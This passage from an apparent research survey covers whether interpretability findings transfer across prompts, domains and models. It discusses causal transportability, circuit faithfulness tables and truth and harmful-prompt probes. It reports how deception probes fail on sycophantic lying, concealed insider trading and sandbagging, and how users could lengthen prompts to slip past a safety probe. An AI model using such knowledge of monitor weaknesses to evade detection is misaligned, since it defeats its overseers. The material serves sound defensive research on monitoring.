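Researchers can also use a selection diagram to bound a classifier's error in an unseen domain. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to compute the worst possible error from the diagram and data from the source domains. In one of its constructed examples, neither low error in the source domains nor using only direct causes of the label ensured low error in the target. One classifier had errors of 1% and 4% in two source domains but 49% in the target, because it relied on a variable whose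 mechanism was much noisier there. A classifier that used only direct causes was wrong 20% of the time in all three domains. The best of the three classifiers used an effect of the label, and its error stayed between 3% and 5% because the mechanism behind that effect was the same in every domain.

### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers use sensitivity analysis to find out how badly an assumption can fail before their conclusion changes. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) apply it to the assumption that outcomes relate to the measured variables in the same way in both populations. Nobody can test this assumption without outcome data from the target population. They tilt the source distribution by an exponential factor, which for a yes-or-no outcome means multiplying the odds by a constant.

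If the probe's odds of catching a harmful prompt of a given length were half as high in deployment as in the tests, it would catch 90% of short prompts instead of 95%, 43% of long ones instead of 60%, and 62% overall instead of 74%. For an operator who needs it to catch at least 70% overall, the probe would fall short once the odds were about a fifth lower than in the tests. The operator can then judge whether a drop of that size is plausible.

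*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole causal models. Its method gives an interval for the target effect even when no formula exists or nobody has collected target data, provided that researchers can set an upper limit on how far the mechanisms may have shifted. In synthetic tests and on one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. For a new target, researchers have to choose that limit without knowing the actual shift.

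### Carrying a steering effect to a second model

Return to the invented case in which a team steers Model A with a vector v and a company wants the same effect on Model B. Let X be whether someone adds the vector, Z the kind of prompt, H the activations in later layers, and Y whether the model refuses. For new prompts to Model A, the selection diagram is

S → Z, Z → H, X → H, H → Y

Here interpretability has an advantage over medicine. The weights are the same in both settings, so the model will process any prompt in the same way. The team can measure the steering effect for each kind of prompt and reweight the results to match the mix of prompts in the new setting. But this guarantee covers only identical prompts. If Z records only whether a prompt is "short" or "long", everything else about the prompt is a background factor whose distribution may differ between settings, and H needs an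 S node too.

For Model B, the diagram needs further S nodes whatever the categories:

S → Z, S → H, S → Y, Z → H, X → H, H → Y

The effect may now differ for every kind of prompt. Reweighting the team's results by the company's mix of prompts would estimate what v does to Model A on those prompts, which is not what the company wants to know.

Even this diagram assumes too much similarity between the two settings. A selection diagram requires both settings to have the same variables, and Felekis and colleagues also require the same interventions. But in Model B, H is a vector in a different space, and the company would add a refitted vector instead of v. The diagram therefore shows why the formula fails, but strictly speaking it does not represent both systems accurately.

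Evidence about where models differ might justify removing some S nodes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the internal representations of several language models on a similarity index from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.875 before the layers where the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input should generalise better than findings about reasoning in late layers. That would make it especially hard to justify removing the S node on Y. But two models can have similar representations and use them differently, so a high score is not enough to justify removing an S node from the earlier layers either.

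The company can experiment on Model B directly, since anyone with access to the model's activations can steer it and measure the result. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory assumes that nobody can experiment in the target. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) notes that researchers can rebuild a refusal direction in a new model from 16 prompts per class, and that maps for carrying tools between models work only within the regions they were fitted on. For refusal, a new experiment takes so little work that transporting the old result saves little.

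### When only a few models are available

Averaging the effect over several source models does not remove the S nodes. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes the usual pooling of studies as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". A better approach is to estimate how the effect depends on the models' characteristics, but there are usually more relevant characteristics than models.

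Economists face the same problem when carrying results from one country to another. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) illustrates it with a numerical example of two sites, which is easy to adapt to language models. Suppose that a steering effect depends on model size and the amount of safety training, and that each step up in either changes the effect by a fixed number of percentage points. One source model is low on both. The other is one step higher on both, and its effect is 12 points larger. The two contributions must add up to 12, but they could be 6 and 6, or 30 and −18.

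For a target two steps above the smaller model in both size and safety training, the effect is 24 points larger than in that model, however the 12-point difference between the two source models is split between those characteristics. For a target with the larger model's size and the smaller model's safety training, the effect depends on the split, so the data place no limit on it. If researchers assume that neither characteristic contributes more than 10 points in either direction, the effect must be between 2 and 10 points larger than in the smaller model. Running more prompts through the source models would make the 12-point estimate more precise but would not reveal the split.

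Boyarsky and colleagues applied the framework to seven microcredit experiments, predicting the effect in each country from the other six. The experiments in Bosnia and Morocco had found nearly equal effects on household revenue, 79.8 and 80.9 units. Under the same three restrictions on how country characteristics could matter, the predicted range was 37.1 to 127.3 for Bosnia and −1,653 to 4,763 for Morocco, whose lending conditions were much further outside the variation among the source countries.

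The Bosnian range was also fragile. It depended on the strong restriction that no interaction between characteristics matters more than any single characteristic. Dropping any one of the six source countries made even the sign of the effect uncertain, and allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −1,070 and 1,407. Boyarsky and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose their restrictions in advance, add them one at a time, and report how the range changes at each step. The framework also assumes, without testing it, that the contributions add up in a simple way.

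Separating the effects of nine characteristics takes at least ten suitably varied source models, but most interpretability studies have only a handful. A wide range would still be more informative than reporting that "the effect replicated in three models", because it would show which differences between models the study had not tested.

### The problem of the unknown graph

All of this requires a causal graph, and a sceptic can fairly object that nobody knows the right one for a language model. The code specifies every operation and so defines a graph, but that graph has far too many nodes to reason about by hand, and another model has a different one. A useful graph would have nodes such as "recognises that the request is harmful", but interpretability researchers are still trying to find out whether models contain anything like that.

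Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method needs background knowledge about where two populations may differ, and that this is more demanding than drawing a graph for one population. They answer that people who avoid the formalism still make the assumptions. A team that quotes its benchmark detection rate as the rate to expect in deployment has assumed that nothing relevant differs between the two settings. Once the team draws the diagram, a critic can point to a missing S node and ask for the evidence.

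This is a good answer to people who extrapolate informally, but it does not make a formula's result trustworthy. As the language-proficiency example shows, two diagrams can fit the same data and lead to different answers. Running the calculation under several plausible diagrams offers some protection. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) treats the list of shared mechanisms as a prior instead of a known fact, searches over alternatives, and measures how performance declines when part of the list is wrong.

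Checking the assumption directly is often simpler. The probe calculation requires only that the detection rate for each length be the same in both settings, not a complete graph of the model. Fifty labelled harmful prompts of each length from deployment would be enough to reveal a large difference in these rates.

The target distribution of inputs can be as uncertain as the graph. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that for open-ended use of language models, specifying a distribution does not show that future conversations will follow it. Users may also change their prompts in response to the safeguard. If a probe blocks most short harmful prompts, people who want harmful answers have a reason to write long ones. The mix of prompts then depends on the probe, so weights taken from logs that predate it are wrong.

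Joshi and colleagues write that interpretability has "largely not yet adopted" the tools of this theory. They imagine a steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on one set of prompts, and use transportability to ask whether it would work on other prompts or models. Their own proposals are mostly research questions, including one about model editing, in which researchers change a model's weights to alter something it has learned. Such edits often fail on related prompts, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to unexamined transportability assumptions. They ask whether the formal criteria could predict, before an edit, which prompts it should generalise to. To test this, researchers could draw the selection diagram before editing, use it to list the prompts the edit should cover, and then compare that list with the prompts on which the edit works.

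## Testing a circuit on other inputs to the same model

Transfer to new prompts on the same model is the easiest kind to check, since anyone with the weights can run them. These prompts test whether a circuit explains how the model does a task or only how the model handles the prompt template researchers used to find the circuit. Most circuits are found using a few hundred near-identical sentences, so how the model handles the template can differ greatly from how it does the task in general.

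### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When John and Mary reached the shop, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They described the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others lower the attention it receives, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

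In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. They inserted the sentence "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. GPT-2 still favoured "Mary" over "John" about 89% of the time. The circuit outperformed the full model on these prompts, with a faithfulness of 129%, compared with 90% on the original prompts. On prompts that mention Mary three times, its faithfulness was 259%.

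The high scores are an artefact of overwriting every connection outside the circuit with average values. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John", so overwriting the other connections prevents them from detecting the repeated "Mary". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which happens to be the wrong answer. In the full model, one key head splits its attention between the two repeated names.

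When Nainani and colleagues extracted new circuits from the new prompts, they recovered every head in the original circuit, plus some extra connections. The overlap in connections was 92% for the prompts with two Marys and 85% for those with three. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads the model uses. But the three-step algorithm did not generalise, because it predicts failure on prompts that the model solves. The original set of connections also stopped matching the model's behaviour.

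The circuit also diverges from the model on some ordinary prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, which is 0 when the two match. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", so parts of the model outside the circuit may become important when the object is romantic. The data contained only eight objects, and others might also produce large divergences.

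This test was harsher than usual because the replacement prompts could mention a different object and place, which may account for some of the divergence. But a circuit for completing date ranges ("The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17") matched the model much more closely on the same test. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's.

Researchers can find bad cases without testing a million combinations. If they test 59 independently drawn prompts, there is a 95% chance that the worst result is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile. A paper that reports average faithfulness could easily report the worst result too.

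*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by prompt format. The circuits depend strongly on the order in which the two people appear in GPT-2 small, and more on the surface wording in Pythia. Prompt variants that expose a circuit's weaknesses in one model may therefore miss them in another.

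### Running every circuit on every variant

Clusters show that circuits differ, but not whether a circuit from one cluster would work on prompts from another. To find that out, researchers can:

1. Write several variants of the task, changing one thing at a time: the wording, syntax, vocabulary or subject. Check that the model can still do the task on each.
2. Extract a circuit from each variant separately, at least three times, with fresh prompts each time.
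3. Run every circuit on held-out prompts from every variant and record its faithfulness.
4. Compare the differences between variants with the differences between repeated extractions from the same variant.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built tables of this kind for 32 variants of four tasks, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, the connections between components. They measured faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, in which every activation comes from a prompt with a different answer:

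faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) ÷ (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The result can exceed 100% if the circuit outperforms the model, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty one.

The table below shows their results for three kinds of indirect-object prompt on Llama. The filler sentence is "Mary was talking on the phone", which repeats the right answer much as Nainani and colleagues' prompts did. In the three-name prompts, Mary, John and Sam visit a store, and Mary and John give Sam a drink, so the right answer is "Sam".

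| Circuit extracted from | Tested on two names | Tested on two names with filler | Tested on three names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| Two names with filler | 92% | 98% | 73% |
| Three names | 98% | 91% | 98% |

Comparing scores down a column of such a table is more reliable than comparing them along a row, because the prompt variants differ in difficulty and in the two reference scores in the formula. On three-name prompts, for example, the circuit extracted from those prompts scores 98% and the two-name circuit scores 57%, 41 points lower.

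The choice of baseline matters in another of Rai and colleagues' tasks, entity binding, where the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. On Qwen, a circuit extracted from questions about the third box scored 108% on those questions and 39% on questions about the eighth. But the circuit extracted from eighth-box questions scored only 93% on them. The third-box circuit's shortfall on eighth-box questions is therefore 54 points, rather than the 69-point difference between its own two scores.

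Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeds the noise floors of both variants. To estimate a variant's floor, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts and measured how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between them. The floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, typically about 6 points. It accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the extraction. A second circuit extracted from the same variant might score differently, and measuring that difference would require repeated extractions.

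### Measuring overlap

Many studies compare circuits by their edges instead of running them on each other's prompts. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

If two 100-edge circuits share 50 edges, they have 150 distinct edges in total, so J = 50 ÷ 150 ≈ 0.33, even though each circuit contains half of the other's edges. Differences in size also lower the index. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge one, J is only 0.5.

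In Rai and colleagues' data, the average overlap between circuits for different variants of a task ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what differed between the variants. Two random sets of 5% of the edges would overlap at 0.026, so the circuits share far more edges than they would by chance. When Rai and colleagues split the data for a single variant in half and extracted a circuit from each half, the two circuits overlapped at only 0.58, so much of the apparent difference between variants is noise.

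### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined this noise in detail. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of random words, then the beginning of the same sequence, and must produce the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

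In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.39 for repeated extractions from the same band. This gap was small but statistically detectable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges the algorithm selects. Someone who had extracted only one circuit per band would have no same-band figure for comparison, and might conclude from the low overlap that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

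The condition that edges came from had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core of edges that appeared in all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges that served only rare words would have raised accuracy mainly on rare words.

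The core of edges shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. A looser core of edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. A likely explanation is that the model has several routes to the same answer and the algorithm keeps a different selection each time, so few edges appear in every extracted circuit. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

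Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the model's internal states between prompts from different bands, a test that does not depend on the extracted circuits. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The choice of which connections to disable can hide these differences. Many studies leave active all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the algorithm rejected. In the largest model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, accuracy rose by 22 points. A transfer table based on this test could show high scores throughout even if the connections the algorithm selected transferred badly, so keeping only those connections is safer.

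Repeating extractions takes a lot of compute. The 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, on models far smaller than those in commercial use, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions per condition for models with a billion parameters or more. Researchers who can run only one extraction per variant can still test the circuits on each other's prompts, but they should not infer much from how much the circuits overlap.

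### Unrelated tasks that share components

High overlap can be misleading too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. They first treated each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. With one standard extraction method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits that two methods extracted for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the method affected the result more than the task did. Comparisons between variants should therefore use a single method.

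Li and Subramani then disabled the circuits. With the first method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks probably do processing that any task needs, so finding them in two circuits does not show that the tasks share an algorithm.

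Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. Disabling a task's own neurons reduced performance by 27 to 29 points more than disabling another task's neurons, but the neurons in the circuit varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half the prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. In circuits made of whole components, the equivalent share was roughly 80% to 90%.

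A simple precaution is to add an unrelated task to the transfer table. If the circuit also performs well on that task, its success on other variants is weak evidence that it explains the task it is supposed to explain.

Faithfulness on several variants is also weak evidence of a single mechanism if researchers extracted the circuit from those variants pooled together. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama using addition and entity binding. The addition circuit scored −17% on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 12% on addition. A circuit extracted from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts scored 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. Nearly all its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. Without those circuits for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken the pooled circuit for one general mechanism.

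### When a failed transfer points to a different mechanism

For 136 pairs of variants, Rai and colleagues tested each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7.

Low overlap between two circuits is not evidence of different mechanisms if each circuit also works on the other's task. On Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three overlap at 0.36, yet both score 93% on two-number sums and 90% on three-number sums. The third-box and eighth-box circuits on Qwen overlap more, at 0.46, but do not transfer in either direction. Judging by overlap alone, one would wrongly expect the Qwen pair to transfer better. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) similarly reports that activations from one task's circuit can repair the model's behaviour on another task even when the two circuits share few neurons.

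Transfer in only one direction has more than one possible explanation. The three-name circuit in the table works well on two-name prompts, but the two-name circuit does badly on three-name prompts, perhaps because three names require everything that two names do, plus some further steps. Circuit size can also produce this pattern. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on common words, while circuits from common words reached 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. In either case, the failure shows that the smaller or simpler circuit is incomplete for the new prompts, but not that the model uses a different mechanism for them.

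A transfer table's strongest evidence is failure in both directions, where each circuit fails on the other's prompts. Four of the seven cases involve indirect objects. In all three models, circuits for ordinary names and for labels such as "Person X" failed on each other's prompts. The other three cases involve questions about the last box in the list. But in three of the seven pairs, one of the two shortfalls exceeded the noise floor by two points or less. The floor doesn't include noise from extraction, so those three two-way failures could disappear if someone repeated the extractions. The third-box and eighth-box pair is more secure, with shortfalls of 54 and 12 points against a floor of about 6.

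Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one, with the first token of the prompt determining which applied. In six of the models, disabling attention heads damaged only copying and disabling MLPs damaged only recall, so the two mechanisms were known to be separate before anyone extracted a circuit. Circuits for the same rule overlapped at 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The models were tiny and the rules deliberately unlike each other, so the tests could still miss subtler differences in a large model. If two circuits from a large model fail on each other's prompts, researchers can run the same kind of check by disabling the differing parts in the full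 model and seeing whether each set matters only for its own variant.

These tests rely on researchers having thought of the variants that matter. Rai and colleagues propose using the model's internals to find variants, by grouping prompts according to which edges seem to contribute to each answer and then extracting a circuit from each group. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. In the other pairs, it was not consistently better than a random split.

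## Testing probes and features in other domains

Researchers can build the same kind of transfer table for probes, and it takes far less computing, because they can store a model's activations once and fit as many probes to them as they like. Such a table might show, for example, whether a probe trained on false statements about cities also detects lies that a model tells to please its user. The procedure is:

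1. Collect labelled examples from several domains, including some where the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer.
2. Train a probe on each domain and test it on unseen examples from every domain.
3. Train one more probe on all the domains together and test it on each.
4. Train on all the domains except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each domain.

As with circuits, the score of a probe trained and tested on the same domain is the benchmark for probes transferred to that domain. Training one probe jointly on all the domains tests whether a single direction works in every domain. Training without one domain and then testing on it gives a better idea of how a probe will do on data that nobody has labelled yet. Researchers should choose the layer and the type of probe without looking at the transfer scores, or those scores will be too optimistic.

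The shortcut-breaking examples in step 1 are easy to leave out. *Rift* (2026) collected honest answers and lies from a small Qwen model on 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so a probe that detected only the template would also have scored 1.000. The paper suggests a stricter test of training on one format of deception and testing on another.

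### Truth probes across ten datasets

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, from February 2026, builds a much more demanding table for Llama 3.3 70B. Five of its datasets contain true and false statements of different types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If a = b and b = c, then a equals c")
- fictional ("Peter Pan can fly")
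- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

Two more datasets are designed to rule out shortcuts a probe might use. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science and maths questions to establish its own answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular option. If the model switched from its own answer to the user's, that counted as a lie. In the matching honest cases, the user favoured the model's own answer. In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates what the user expects and counts as the lie. The last three datasets come from earlier honesty benchmarks, including one in which the model conceals insider trading.

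Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For instance, the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But the same probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

One probe, trained on expectation-inverted lies, did considerably worse than guessing when tested on the five truth types. It scored about 0.28, which means it ranked most pairs of statements backwards. This is probably because the inverted dataset labels true statements as lies, so a probe that partly relies on literal truth learns it with the wrong sign.

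A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, about as well as the best single-domain probe. But its training data included every kind of lie in the table, so its success is little evidence that it would detect kinds missing from that data. The researchers warn that new types of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector. They also chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among the truth types, which probably inflates those transfer scores a little but does not explain the failures on the two kinds of lying.

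### Why a failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

It is tempting to conclude from the scores of 0.55 that the model represents sycophantic lies and factual falsehoods in unrelated ways. The success of joint training shows that this does not follow, and a small example shows why. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates:

| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
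| Domain A | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Domain B | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The first coordinate tracks truth in both domains. The second, which perhaps tracks whether the user would agree, correlates positively with truth in domain A and negatively in domain B. Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones in domain A gives a probe that points along (1, 2). In domain B, this probe gives true statements a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and false ones a score of 3, so its AUROC is 0. The first coordinate alone still separates true from false in both domains, so a general direction exists. Training on both domains finds it because the second coordinate averages out.

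The success of a joint probe can mislead in the opposite way, as can a circuit extracted from pooled tasks. If a model represented truth only along the first coordinate in one domain and only along the second in another, the direction (1, 1) would classify statements in both perfectly, even though the model had no single concept of truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* looked for both general and domain-specific truth directions by repeatedly training a joint probe, removing its direction from the activations and training another. The first joint direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found directions that worked in one domain but were near chance in the others. They conclude that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist with others that work in some domains but not all.

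The general direction was of little use for steering. On 1,024 factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and a test on factual questions favours directions learned from facts. Still, the results fit the possibility that the joint probe had combined several specific directions into one that the model itself does not use.

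### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v ÷ (|u| |v|)

This treats every dimension of the activations equally. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation in the truth datasets is in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions with little effect on their scores.

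The Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting the dimensions by how much the test data vary along them:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv ÷ √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples.

For instance, take u = (1, 2) and v = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.6, which suggests that the probes disagree. Now suppose that the test data have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. Then

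cos_Σ(u, v) = (100 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 × (−2)) ÷ (100 × 1² + 1 × 2²) = 96 ÷ 104 ≈ 0.92

The probes differ only in a coordinate that hardly varies, so they rank the examples in nearly the same order. In domain B of the earlier example, the same two directions have a Mahalanobis cosine of −1, because the second coordinate dominates there. How similar two directions are therefore depends on the data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared each probe with one trained on the target domain. In a linear fit, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

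In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an R² above 0.93 in every condition they tried, which covered three models, several layers, and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. The R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. They also explain why the relationship is so nearly a straight line. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each follow a bell curve, then

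AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula assumes that the reference probe separates the classes very well. At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves level off as s grows, and at similar enough rates that plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The relationship weakens when these conditions don't hold. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was computed by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's, as in Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe. It fell to 0.84 in simulations where one class was much rarer than the other.

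The Mahalanobis cosine "predicts" transfer, but training its reference probe requires labelled examples from the target domain. A researcher who has those examples can measure the AUROC directly. The cosine is more useful for interpreting comparisons of directions. For instance, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, but its ordinary cosines correlated only moderately with transfer (0.59), so the perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the tasks have separate representations of truth.

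### Post-training, layers and prompt wording

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that post-training a base model to behave as an assistant can make truth probes less general. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar effect, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. A probe validated on a base model therefore needs retesting on the chat model, even though the two share an architecture and most of their training.

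The paper suggests that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across a few pairs of models. Even in the base models, a score of 0.74 would be too low for a reliable detector.

Whether a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both.

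A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce exactly this reversal, because a match makes the plain statement true and the negated one false. The layer-by-layer analysis supports a similar explanation. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that works regardless of negation. The two were equal by layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Researchers would therefore conclude that truth directions fail on negation if they looked only at layer 7, but that the directions generalise if they looked only at the middle layers.

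Harder statements caused failures that changing the layer did not fix. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. The two-city task may have taught the first probe little about counting, since the model can solve that task by checking each city separately.

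Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the truth directions and lowered the scores of some probes trained without the question. But probes for simple arithmetic transferred better to factual statements when both kinds of statement came with a question. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the failures.

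### Probes for harmful prompts

The most severe failures come from probes meant to detect harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, pairing one dataset of harmful questions at a time with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were 98.8% to 100% accurate on unseen prompts from the same datasets, but only 0% to 43% accurate on the new harmful datasets HarmBench and AdvBench.

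Both new datasets contain only harmful prompts, so those figures are detection rates at a fixed threshold. A probe with a low detection rate could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a new threshold would then fix much of the problem. But further tests suggest that the probes relied on how prompts were phrased rather than on whether they were harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful datasets labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

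This is a harsh test, because each altered prompt differs by only a few words from prompts that the probe had learned to classify as harmful. It still shows that phrasing strongly influenced the probe. Phrasing could also explain the failure on AdvBench, which consists of instructions. If the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe could learn to distinguish questions from instructions and then classify AdvBench prompts as harmless.

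Better training data can greatly improve a probe's performance on new datasets. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes on Gemma 2 9B detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on new datasets and new jailbreaks. Before training, they removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. They also added jailbroken requests and harmless tasks that quote harmful text, such as counting its words, so that alarming words alone no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their probes also differed from Wang and colleagues' in other ways, including the layer and token positions, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

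In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measures the typical loss more systematically, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. With ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

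Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign examples, so a probe could predict their labels by identifying the dataset. This does not explain the whole drop, which was also large on datasets that mixed the two classes. Reweighting the training examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identified each dataset did not eliminate it.

### Two attempts at better transfer

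One remedy is to restrict which parts of the activations a probe may use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes scored 0.71 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and kept the first 100.

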